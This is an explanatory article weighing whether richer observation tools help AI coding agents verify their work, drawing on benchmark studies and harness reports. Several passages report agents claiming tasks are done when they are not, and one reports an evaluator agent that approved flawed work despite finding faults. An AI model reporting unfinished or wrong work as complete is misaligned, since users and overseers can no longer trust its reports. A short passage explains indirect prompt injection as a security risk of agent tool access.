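# Do richer observation tools make AI agents better at checking their work, or riskier?

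## What can an AI agent observe, and how does it check its own work?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it determines that its task is finished. Companies use agents to write and repair software, gather research, operate other programs and handle customer requests. Agents often report a task as done when it is not. One explanation is that they cannot see the effects of their work, and one remedy is to give them a web browser, access keys or data from the live system. Software engineers and security agencies disagree about how much of this access to give agents, because each of these tools also gives attackers a way in and increases the damage the agent can do.

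### The agent loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each pass starts with a prompt, the text the model receives. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs the command and adds the output to the end of the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt and responds again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model requests no more tools and writes a final message, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for."

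That stopping rule doesn't require the file to exist. The loop ends because the model wrote a sentence, which can be false. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, explains how developers can add a stricter rule by attaching a script that keeps the agent working until a check passes (though Claude Code lets the agent stop after the script has blocked it from stopping eight times in a row). According to the guide, an agent without a check it can run has only the signal that the work "looks done".

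The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, feeds back the results and enforces limits. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides, separates three layers. The model chooses the next step, the harness checks that step against its rules and passes it on, and the operating system or an outside service does the work. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions, while other writers use the two words interchangeably. Changing the harness alone can make a large difference. The UT Austin slides cite an experiment in which LangChain, a maker of agent software, reworked the harness around the same model and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 52.8 to 66.5.

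The harness also determines what the agent can observe, since the model receives only what is in its prompt. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a software product for which OpenAI's engineers had Codex write all the code, and concludes that anything the agent cannot access while running "effectively doesn't exist" for it.

### Three kinds of evidence

Self-verification is an agent's check of whether its finished work meets the task's requirements. The evidence can come from the agent's reasoning about its work, from tests it runs, or from the state of the real system.

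Reasoning takes the least effort of the ways an agent can check its work. The agent rereads what it wrote and judges whether it looks right. Before LangChain's engineers reworked their agent's harness, the agent would write a solution, reread it, approve it and stop. Of the engineers' several changes, the one that helped most was a rule that the agent must run a check instead of rereading the code. Rereading gives the agent no new facts, so if it misunderstood the task while writing, it probably still misunderstands it when reviewing.

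Tests give an agent new facts, because a computer runs the code and the result does not depend on the model's opinion of the code. The test then compares that result with an expected one, and the source of truth for that comparison is called the oracle. When an agent writes its own tests, the oracle is the agent's reading of the task. If that reading is wrong, the agent can write both wrong code and a test that the code passes. This is one way to get a false pass, where a check reports no error although the work is wrong.

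Agents' checks often pass wrong solutions. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents through a set of command-line tasks. They took each agent's first complete solution, rebuilt it in a fresh environment, and ran the official grader on it. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, but their checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, while passing about 90% of the correct ones. A pass was therefore weak evidence of correctness, and 52% of the solutions that passed were right.

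*FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents develop the same software over several stages. When the agents' own tests passed, the work also passed the benchmark's hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages, so the agents' tests added almost no information. After a failed stage, the figure dropped to 24.5%. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in engineering simulation, where some agents passed their own checks and then failed an independent evaluation.

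Inspecting the state of the real system can settle questions that a test only approximates. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A confirmation page can also mislead, so WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use browsers, checks the site's own records for the order. Willison's *Agentic manual testing* describes a case familiar to programmers, in which every test passes but the server crashes on startup or an essential part of the page fails to appear.

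But access to a system's real state is not enough. Luo and colleagues counted queries of system state as checks, and the agents they studied still missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. An agent also has to look in the right place and compare what it finds with the right answer.

### Browsers, credentials and telemetry

An observation tool is meant to show the agent the state of something. Most of the argument is about browsers, credentials and production telemetry, and in practice all three tend to let the agent act as well as look.

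A browser lets the agent load a web page and see what a visitor would see. Google's *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* (2025) announced a tool that connects coding agents to the Chrome browser through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Google argued that agents otherwise program "with a blindfold on". With the tool, an agent can take screenshots, read error messages in the browser's console, and inspect the requests that a page sends to servers. It can also click, type, fill in forms, upload files and run scripts in the page, according to Anthropic's *Chrome DevTools*. Those abilities would be hard to remove, because the agent can see some faults only after it presses a button.

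Google later extended the tool to the browser the developer is already using. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) explains that this lets an agent investigate problems on pages that require a sign-in. Chrome asks the developer for permission before each session and shows a banner while it lasts. During the session, the agent can act within accounts the developer has signed in to.

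A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder into a system, such as a database, a payment account or an administrator's page. The credential's permissions determine what an agent can see and do there, and a database key often lets the agent change data as well as read it. Mistakes made this way are harder to reverse than mistakes in editing files. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* cautions that these copies cannot undo actions on databases, outside services or deployments.

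Telemetry is the data a running system records about itself: logs of events, metrics such as response times, and traces that follow one request through the system's parts. Production telemetry comes from the live system rather than a test copy, so it shows what happened to real users. Of the three tools, it comes closest to pure observation, since querying a log does not alter the system that wrote it. But the program that fetches the logs may do other things too. *Your agent is blindfolded* (Lajili, 2026) describes a tool that the AI company Poolside built so that agents could test its product. The tool extracts logs from the running services and can also restart them.

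The harness does not always restrict what these tools can access. Codex runs its own shell commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools that users connect through MCP, so those tools have to enforce their own limits.

### One bug, four levels of access

Suppose an online shop's checkout page charges some customers twice, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The shop's server takes payment by sending a request to a payment company such as Stripe, whose documentation page *Advanced error handling* shows how a double charge can happen. The connection drops before the reply arrives, so the server has no record of whether the charge went through. It sends the request again, and the customer pays twice.

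The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to the payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, Stripe does not repeat the charge. This fails if the shop generates a new key for each attempt. It can also fail if the shop retries too late. Under the first version of its interface, Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and a retry with a removed key can trigger a new charge.

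How much of this the agent could discover depends on its access.

1. **Code and tests only.** The agent can read the payment code and notice that every retry creates a new key. It can write a test in which a stand-in for the payment company drops the first reply, and confirm that the repaired code sends the same key both times. The test passes. The agent still has no way to learn whether this flaw is the one that hit the customers, and the stand-in behaves only as the agent wrote it to behave.

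2. **An isolated copy with a browser and logs.** An isolated copy is a disposable instance of the system, with no connection to production, in which an agent can run and inspect its work. Lopopolo's team gave Codex a copy of this kind for each change, complete with logs and metrics, and discarded it after the task. In the shop's copy the agent can open the checkout page, press "Pay" twice in quick succession, and watch two requests go out with different keys. That is a separate cause, which the retry test would have missed. (Stripe suggests deriving the key from the shopping cart to prevent it.) If the copy uses a simulated payment service, no money moves and the agent can click freely. But no real customers use the copy, and it may be gone long before a 24-hour limit could matter.

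3. **Read-only production telemetry.** The agent can search for real orders with two charges. Perhaps the charges fall 26 hours apart, which would point to an overnight job that retries failed payments after Stripe has removed their keys. Neither the test nor the copy was likely to reveal that. Once the repair is live, the agent can also watch whether the double charges stop. It sees only what the shop chose to record, however. When Stripe's server returns a general error, Stripe advises treating the outcome as unknown, because the operation may have taken effect anyway. The shop's log could show a failure where the customer's bank statement shows a payment.

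4. **Production credentials.** With a key to the payment account, the agent can retrieve the charges themselves and match them against the shop's orders. Stripe recommends retrieving the record in question when an outcome is uncertain, and no lower level offers evidence this direct. The same key may also permit refunds and new charges, so an agent that tries out its repair here could take money from a real person. Much depends on which key the owner hands over. Stripe offers restricted keys that carry only chosen permissions, and a key that can read charges and do nothing else is a far smaller risk than one that controls the account.

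### The two positions

Developers who favor wider observation point out that if an agent cannot check its result, a person has to. Lajili argues that this limits how much work anyone can delegate. When an agent places a button too far to the left, he would rather ask what would let it notice the mistake than tell it where the button belongs, since an agent that can notice will need less help next time. When Codex failed, Lopopolo's team similarly asked which capability was missing. After the engineers gave it a browser and telemetry, Codex could reproduce a bug, fix it and operate the application to confirm the fix. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also advises developers to supply tools with which the agent can see, measure or interact with its result. All of these accounts come from people who build agents for a living, and Lopopolo adds that nobody should expect the same behavior elsewhere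 without a similar investment in tooling.

Security specialists start by asking what an agent could do if something went wrong. One concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read so that the agent treats them as its own task. This can work because tool results enter the same prompt as the user's request. Specialists usually recommend least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs.

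In joint guidance with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) advises organizations not to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems". The Australian partner, ASD's ACSC (2026), recommends introducing agents incrementally and keeping them to low-risk tasks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from a software-security project, links these concerns to actual incidents, including some in which hidden prompts caused AI assistants to leak data. It also warns of leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, recommends least-privilege access to tools and explicit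 approval gates.

The browser and logs in Lopopolo's account belonged to an isolated copy, so the agencies' warning about sensitive data and critical systems hardly applies. The conflict becomes serious at the third and fourth levels of the checkout example, where the evidence comes from production. Whether the agent should have that access depends on whether the evidence catches enough wrong work to justify it, and whether the agent could get the same evidence with less access.

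## Why do some developers think agents fail for lack of evidence?

Supporters of better observation tools argue that many agent failures come from errors that appear only when the program runs, and not in the code or the reasoning that produced it. An agent that never sees such an error cannot fix it, and rewording the agent's instructions does not change what it can see. They conclude that developers should spend less effort on the prompt and more on showing the agent the results of its work.

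A software team described on sam-www.pages.dev how its product failed to start an AI agent in a workspace. The code called a function named `createAgentSessionOnNode()`, but despite its name, the function only registered a record of a session, and nothing ever started the agent. The team's tests, 828 of them in the frontend package alone, still passed because they checked the components separately, and each worked on its own.

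A reader who followed the function to its end could have found that error in the code, though the team partly blamed the misleading name for hiding it. So the claim that errors "cannot be seen" from the code is usually too strong. Finding them by reading can take far more work than finding them by running the program. Deepnote's *our notes on building agents* makes this weaker claim about debugging a whole product, which has "too many moving parts to reason from code alone".

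*Harness engineering for coding agent users*, which Birgitta Böckeler published in April 2026, distinguishes guides from sensors. Guides, such as rules and reference documents, steer an agent before it acts. Sensors, such as logs, browsers and review agents, report on what it did. Böckeler recommends both. *Fragments* (2026), a column on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, favors sensors more strongly. It advises developers to "build better review surfaces, not better prompts" and to have the agent check its work in a realistic environment before it asks a person.

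There is some evidence that guides do little. HumanLayer's *Skill Issue* summarizes a study in which researchers at ETH Zurich tested 138 files of standing instructions for coding agents. Files written by people improved results by only about 4%, and files written by language models made results worse while raising costs by more than 20%. But those files gave general instructions for a whole codebase, and two experiments described below found that a specific instruction about the task can matter much more.

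### The self-correction research of 2023

The argument appeared in research in 2023, after several groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this without giving the models any outside information. A model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again.

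The second answers were usually worse. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When GPT-3.5 changed a math answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

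Some earlier experiments found improvements because the experimenters had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so no correct answer could be changed to a wrong one. Under the same rule, GPT-4's GSM8K score rose to 97.5%. This method has little practical use because it requires the user to have the correct answers already.

Huang and colleagues recommended using outside feedback where it is available, such as the result of running code. They called the software that runs the code "the perfect verifier", provided the problem clearly specifies what the code should do, for example through tests. An agent that writes its own tests from a mistaken reading of the task does not meet that condition.

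Five months earlier, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a method built around this kind of feedback. The model writes an answer, checks it with a tool, critiques it based on what the tool returned, and then revises it. For factual questions, the tool was a Google search. ChatGPT's average F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, rose by 7.7 points across three sets of questions. When the model had to generate the evidence from memory instead of searching, the gain shrank to 2.3 points. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with the tool and nothing without it.

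The math results were less favorable to the argument. The model wrote a short program to solve each problem, and the tool ran the program and returned the result or an error message. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the tool, but it also gained 4.5 points without it. On SVAMP, another set of math problems, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points with or without the tool.

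The difference probably arises because a search can supply a fact the model lacks. Running a program to solve a word problem produces a number, but the model still has to decide whether that number is right. An error message is informative, but if the model misread the problem, its program can still run without errors.

Gou and colleagues also used a tool to make text less toxic. The tool was Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, which they also used to grade the results. The probability that ChatGPT produced at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts fell from 19% to 4% with the tool, and rose to 22% without it. With the tool, the model could revise its text using scores from the same service that graded it, which few agents outside a laboratory can do.

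*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) soon disputed the pessimistic view of self-correction. The models and tasks have also changed. Agents now work for hours on software and run checks without prompting, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to how well a current model can review its own code. The distinction between rereading an answer and learning something new about it has held up better. But Luo and colleagues' results showed that new information doesn't guarantee a correct judgment.

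### OpenAI's Codex experiment

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI put the argument into practice. Between late August 2025 and February 2026, Codex wrote about a million lines of code for the team's product through roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

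As Codex produced more code, the engineers ran out of time to check it. So they gave Codex the browser and telemetry described earlier, with a separate running copy of the app for each change. In the browser, Codex recorded the app's state before and after an action, applied a fix, restarted the app and tried again. It could also search the logs, metrics and traces with standard query languages.

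The telemetry let the engineers assign tasks that an agent could hardly finish by reading code alone. Lopopolo gives the example of asking Codex to make the service start in under 800 milliseconds. Codex could measure the startup time, edit the code, restart the service and measure again. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, frequently while the engineers slept.

Eventually Codex could take a bug fix from a single prompt to a merged change, with one video of the failure and another of the app working after the fix. Engineers could review the changes but did not have to. The method is expensive. According to Latent Space, Lopopolo has called it borderline "negligent" to use fewer than a billion tokens a day, which costs roughly $2,000 to $3,000. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

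Lopopolo cautions that other teams would need a similar investment to match these results. The team also does not know how coherent the design of a codebase written entirely by agents will remain over several years.

The tools for seeing the app were only part of that investment. The engineers replaced one long instruction file with a short map to organized documentation. They enforced a strict architecture with automatic rules, and the error messages included instructions for Codex to repair each violation. Other agents reviewed Codex's changes. The engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated much of that work.

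The model improved during the same period. Tessl's summary of a later interview with Lopopolo reports that output rose to 70 pull requests per engineer per week "across model versions". These accounts don't show how much of the increase came from better observation.

The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of whether the agent checked its work well. In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, an early response to the report, Böckeler found that the report didn't explain how the team verified the product's functionality and behavior. Lopopolo does describe Codex operating the app to confirm its fixes, but he gives no figures for how often those confirmations were right or how many bugs the browser caught that the tests had missed.

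### Anthropic's long-running harnesses

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a remedy for agents that stop too soon. Late in a project, a new session of the agent would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. To prevent this, a first agent turned the user's request into a list of features and marked every one as failing. For a copy of Anthropic's chat website, the list had more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it. Later agents worked through the list.

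The list did not stop agents from marking features as complete too early. According to ZenML's summary of the work, they would run unit tests, which check small pieces of code, or send a single request to the server, without confirming that the feature worked for a user. The engineers then told the agents to test each feature with Puppeteer, a program that operates a web browser. Agents still had trouble with the browser's own alert boxes, which Puppeteer does not easily show, according to another summary, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*.

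In 2026 Anthropic went further and gave the checking to a separate agent. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a harness with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a full specification, and a generator writes the software. An evaluator then operates the finished app through Playwright, another browser-control program, and tests its server and database. If the work falls below a set standard on any criterion, the evaluator sends it back with a description of the faults.

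Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to build a tool for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | The one-sentence request | 16 features in ten stages |
| Separate evaluator | No | Yes |
| Resulting game | Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls | Playable, with faults in the physics and level design |

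The single agent's product looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. In the full harness, the evaluator had tried to play and had also found smaller faults, including a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a selection, a Delete key that did not delete, and a bug that made the server mistake the word "reorder" for a number. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), reports that the server bug had passed the unit tests.

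These faults are good evidence for the first part of the argument, since using the app exposed real errors that tests had missed. In early runs, though, the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work anyway. It needed better instructions rather than more evidence, and Rajasekaran had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt over several rounds before its judgments were reasonable.

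*An Agent That Hunts Bugs in My App While I Sleep*, on debbie.codes, describes a similar experience with an agent that explores an app looking for bugs. The developer easily got the agent to find bugs, but called getting it to report them honestly "the whole game".

The evaluator became less useful as the model improved. With Opus 4.6, the generator could handle many tasks that had previously needed a check, and Rajasekaran considered the evaluator "unnecessary overhead" for those tasks. The evaluator still helped with work at the limit of the model's ability. In a later run to build a music production program, it found that the record button changed state but captured no sound, and that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

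That run cost about $125, of which the evaluator's three rounds of checking came to only about $10. Most of the added expense was the $43 for the generator's second and third rounds of building, which acted on the evaluator's criticism.

The music program's evaluator was also limited in what it could observe. It could operate the controls, but Claude could not hear the result. The program worked, but listeners judged its music to be poor, according to Prabaker and Wilson.

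### When the final output is not enough

A screenshot or finished product can show that something is wrong without showing why. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied a case in which this stopped an agent from making progress. The agent wrote code for Blender, a 3D graphics program, to create a scene with a house, two or three trees, and one or two cars. A person gave feedback on the rendered picture without reading the code. To succeed, a scene had to contain all the objects, at plausible sizes, resting on the ground and not overlapping.

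Wang and Wang gave three groups of runs instructions of increasing detail. Each group had ten runs, and all thirty failed. The agent could write most of the code it needed, but it kept switching between two mistakes:

1. The agent checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the program rejected every position until it ran out of time. The person saw a scene with no trees or cars and reported that objects were missing.
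2. The agent rewrote the placement code and left the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars now appeared, but some overlapped with the house. The person reported the overlap.
3. The agent put everything back into the collision check, including the ground, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

The person's feedback was accurate each time, but it did not identify the bug because several different bugs can produce the same picture. Wang and Wang call this the observability gap. They suggest showing some of what happens between the code and the picture, such as a message that the placement step timed out. With that message, the person or the agent might have worked out that the objects were missing because no position had passed the check.

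To test their explanation, Wang and Wang ran a fourth group of tests with one added instruction, to exclude the ground from collision checks. All three tests reached a successful scene within three feedback cycles. The researchers take this as strong support for the view that missing information was the main obstacle.

The result supports a narrower conclusion. The new instruction gave the agent the solution, whereas a log would have given it a clue, and the experiment did not test whether the agent could have worked out the solution from that. The researchers also allowed the successful group three cycles but stopped the others after two. And the fix was a sentence in the prompt, which does not fit well with the advice to improve what the agent can see instead of its instructions. Wang and Wang acknowledge that the study covered one kind of task, one human evaluator and one family of models.

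### How well do these reports support the argument?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts come from people who built the systems, and neither compares an agent with a browser to an otherwise identical agent without one. In the game-maker comparison, the full harness had a more ambitious plan, a separate evaluator and 18 times as long to work. Rajasekaran reports one run of each version. Prabaker presents the $200 run as an expensive experiment and does not recommend it as the normal way to build an app.

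The difference in cost is a particular problem, which Huang and colleagues warned about in 2023. They compared having several copies of a model debate an answer with asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%. Much of the apparent benefit of debate came from having more attempts. A fair test of the game-maker harness would also give the single agent $200 to spend, perhaps on 22 attempts.

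Rajasekaran's later work came closer to an experiment because he removed one part of the harness at a time. Without the planner, the generator built an app with fewer features, which suggests that planning had contributed to the original result independently of the evaluator's observations.

Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. Prabaker and Wilson describe agents that lose track of earlier work, attempt too much at once, or accept an incomplete result. Giving agents a browser mainly helps with the last problem. Engineers at Cursor, a code editor company, had agents build a web browser and concluded that the task was too large to take on whole. Dividing it up did not help much at first because the agents could not communicate with one another. Newer models that followed instructions more precisely brought better results.

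The advice to prefer better observation tools to better prompts is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic's evaluator needed both, and adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to fix the Blender task. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-3.5 to write a passage using a long list of words. Reviewing its own work raised the share of words it included from 53% to 61%. When they told it at the start to include all of the words, it reached 82% on the first attempt, and a review then lowered the score to 75%. If an agent fails because nobody told it what was required, a clearer request may be the simpler fix.

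Running and using a product exposes errors that tests and rereading miss, and this is the strongest part of the argument. Developers are already acting on it. For example, *Playwright and Agent-Browser Support* (2026) announced that agents in the coding tool Kiro could open and test the apps they build in a browser inside a sandbox.

OpenAI's telemetry came from isolated copies of the app, and Anthropic's evaluator clicked through software that another agent had just written, so neither needed access to a live system. Both reports support letting an agent run and inspect its own work, but they offer no evidence that access to production data or credentials would have helped catch more errors.

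## How much does checking against real outcomes improve results?

To measure how much checking helps, researchers need to know whether the work was right before the agent checked it and whether the final answer was right. Luo and colleagues recorded both for their ten agents. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final answer, even though the agents' checks missed many errors.

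### From first solution to final answer

The agents attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench2.1 three times. The harness gave them a terminal but no instruction to verify anything. Three language models read the record of each attempt, marked the command that completed the first full solution, and classified the outcome of the agent's next round of checks. Luo and colleagues ran the official grader on a rebuilt copy of each first solution.

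In one task, the agent had to finish a proof that n + m = m + n. It filled in the missing steps and ran a compiler, which found an error and showed which line it was on. The agent corrected the line, compiled the proof again and stopped. The grader accepted the result.

Most of the rates varied widely from agent to agent:

| Measure | Average of ten agents | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 31.93% | 12.02–49.24% |
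| First solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Wrong solutions that the check exposed | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |
| Final answers that were correct | 57.34% | 26.60–78.65% |

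The 25.4-point gain covers everything the agents did after their first solution. Luo and colleagues did not run the agents without the ability to check their work, so they could not isolate the effect of checking. Multiplying each agent's rates together suggests that repairing errors exposed by the first round of checks accounts for roughly 18 of the 25 points. The rest presumably came from later rounds of checks and other revisions. The labels also contain some errors, and on 20 records that people had reviewed, the three labeling models were fully correct between 77% and 87% of the time.

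The strongest agents were not the best at exposing their own mistakes. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while those of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, exposed 69.8%. This is probably because GPT-5.5 got the easy parts right the first time, so its remaining errors were harder to find. GPT-5.5 fixed about 75% of its exposed errors, compared with 24% for the smaller model. Across the ten agents, repair rates had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy, although a more capable model would probably do better on both.

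### Why a pass means more from a better agent

Only about half of the solutions that passed were correct, mainly because most first solutions were wrong. Of every 1,000 first solutions, 312 were correct, and about 282 of those passed. Of the 688 wrong ones, 38.57%, or about 265, also passed. So about 282 of the 547 passing solutions were correct, or 52%.

Bayes' rule expresses this for any starting accuracy. If a is the share of first solutions that are correct, then:

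chance that a passed solution is correct = 0.9025a ÷ [0.9025a + 0.3857(1 − a)]

If 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct, then about 31% of all first solutions were correct, close to the 31.93% that Luo and colleagues measured directly. If 70% of first solutions were correct, the same checks would make a pass right about 85% of the time. Both calculations treat the few checks that gave no usable result as passes when the solution was wrong.

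So a pass can become more trustworthy even if the check doesn't improve. But the 85% figure is somewhat optimistic because it assumes a better agent's errors would be just as easy to expose. With GPT-5.5's own rates, the result at 70% is about 81%. Anyone deciding how far to trust an agent's "all checks passed" needs to know how often that agent gets similar work right on the first attempt.

### One product's gain, taken apart

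*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from checking in Leni, an AI business analyst sold by the company Dastidar runs. Leni scored 91.25% on SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that does Leni's editing, scored 80.25% on its own. The verification loop contributed 1.5 points of that 11-point difference.

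The loop addresses a specific blind spot. The program through which the model edits a workbook writes formulas without calculating them, so the model never sees the values they produce. Leni handles this in five steps:

1. Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
2. LibreOffice, a free office suite, recalculates every formula.
3. A separate program reads the resulting values.
4. A small model trained for the purpose compares those values with what the task required.
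5. If the small model flags a discrepancy, Opus 4.6 corrects it and the comparison runs again. The loop runs at most twice.

The loop ran on 397 tasks and flagged eight workbooks, all of which were wrong. Opus 4.6 repaired six of them, and those six repairs account for the 1.5-point gain. The comparison model approved another 32 wrong workbooks.

Dastidar attributes the other 9.5 points to prompting and the structure around the model. That split probably understates the value of checking in general, because the version of Leni without the recalculation loop still included some self-validation. Dastidar also took the 80.25% baseline from a public leaderboard, where the model had a three-line prompt, rather than rerunning it.

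Leni had less room to improve than Luo's agents because about 90% of its workbooks were correct before the loop ran, compared with 32% of the agents' first solutions on TerminalBench2.1. Its comparison model also caught only 20% of the remaining errors. Luo's 25.4-point gain includes all later work on a solution, whereas Dastidar's 1.5-point gain counts only the tasks that one mechanism fixed.

### Types of oracle

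Recalculation uses what Dastidar calls a deterministic oracle, which is an outside program, such as LibreOffice or a compiler, that runs the work again. Dastidar expects this kind of oracle to catch the most errors.

For questions that have no such program, Leni uses what Dastidar calls a self-reflective oracle, a fixed procedure for re-examining the question. Dastidar tested it on BullshitBench, a set of 100 professional-sounding questions built on invented premises. Leni splits each question into its claims and checks whether each one is valid before answering. With this procedure, Opus 4.6 rejected 97% of the false premises, up from 87%. Such a system risks rejecting unusual but legitimate questions too, but Leni rejected none in a separate test of 100 difficult, valid questions.

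Leni handles long research tasks with a planner-mediated oracle, which compares the result of each step with an overall plan. A planning model receives each result in a structured form and can revise the plan. On GAIA, a test of such tasks, it did so on about 38% of tasks, mostly because a source had failed. Dastidar estimates that this checking added about one point to the score, but the estimate is based on internal runs whose selection rules were poorly recorded.

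A deterministic oracle such as LibreOffice can establish that a cell contains 4,200, but the model still has to decide whether that is what the user wanted. Dastidar suspects that a stricter comparison would have caught many of the 32 missed errors, though nobody had yet examined them one by one. Even when a browser displays a page accurately, the model likewise has to judge whether the page is right.

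### Can a model judge its own work?

Dastidar also tried giving the comparison step to Opus 4.6, the model that had edited the workbook. LibreOffice still supplied the recalculated values, so the evidence did not change, but the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. On BullshitBench, a similar swap lowered correct rejections by 4 to 5 points. Dastidar attributes this to a model's tendency to rationalize what it has just written, which fits earlier findings that language models favor their own text.

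The experiment is too small to establish this. Each figure comes from a single run, and a difference between six tasks and two could be partly chance. Also, unlike Opus 4.6, the small model had not written the workbook and had been specially trained for the comparison. To separate those effects, Dastidar would have needed to test another large model that had neither written the workbook nor been trained for the comparison.

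Having a model judge its own work still seems to help somewhat when the judgment is based on observations from a browser. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes an agent that builds a web page, opens it in a browser and passes the observations to a critic model. When Qwen3.5-9B critiqued its own pages, the two reported scores were 45.1 and 51.0, up from 40.4 and 42.8 with a single attempt. A stronger critic produced larger gains. Some of the improvement may have come from extra attempts, because the agent had three rounds of revision and could keep its best version.

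Using a separate judge is no guarantee either, as Rajasekaran found when Anthropic's evaluator agent discovered real faults and approved the work anyway.

### When does checking make results worse?

A check can also flag work that was correct, and the agent may then damage it while trying to fix it. Dastidar includes this possibility in a formula for the reliability of a single step in a longer task:

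p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- **p** is the chance that the agent gets the step right without a check.
- **c** is the catch rate, the chance that the check flags a wrong step.
- **r** is the fix rate, the chance that the agent repairs a wrong step once the check has flagged it.
- **f** is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check flags a correct step.
- **b** is the breakage rate, the chance that the agent damages a correct step in response to a false alarm.
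- **p'** is the chance that the step is right after the check and any correction.

The term p(1 − fb) covers correct steps that stay correct, and (1 − p)cr covers wrong steps that the check catches and the agent repairs.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and one wrong step ruins the result. Without checks, the task succeeds 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. A check with the rates Dastidar measured for spreadsheets (c = 0.20, r = 0.75 and no false alarms) raises each step's reliability to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.9575, and the task then succeeds about 65% of the time. Over fifty steps, the same check raises success from about 8% to 11%, a larger relative gain, but most attempts still fail.

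Checking helps only when the agent repairs more steps than it breaks, that is, when (1 − p)cr > pfb. In the ten-step example, the false-alarm rate times the breakage rate (fb) must stay below about 0.0079. If the agent breaks every correct step that is wrongly flagged, about eight false alarms per 1,000 correct steps cancel the benefit. If it breaks half of them, the limit is about 16 per 1,000. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 50% breakage rate would lower the whole task's success rate to about 50%, ten points below the rate with no check.

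The limit gets stricter as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to damage. At p = 0.99, with the same catch and fix rates, fb can be at most about 0.0015. Dastidar observed no false alarms on 357 correct workbooks, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

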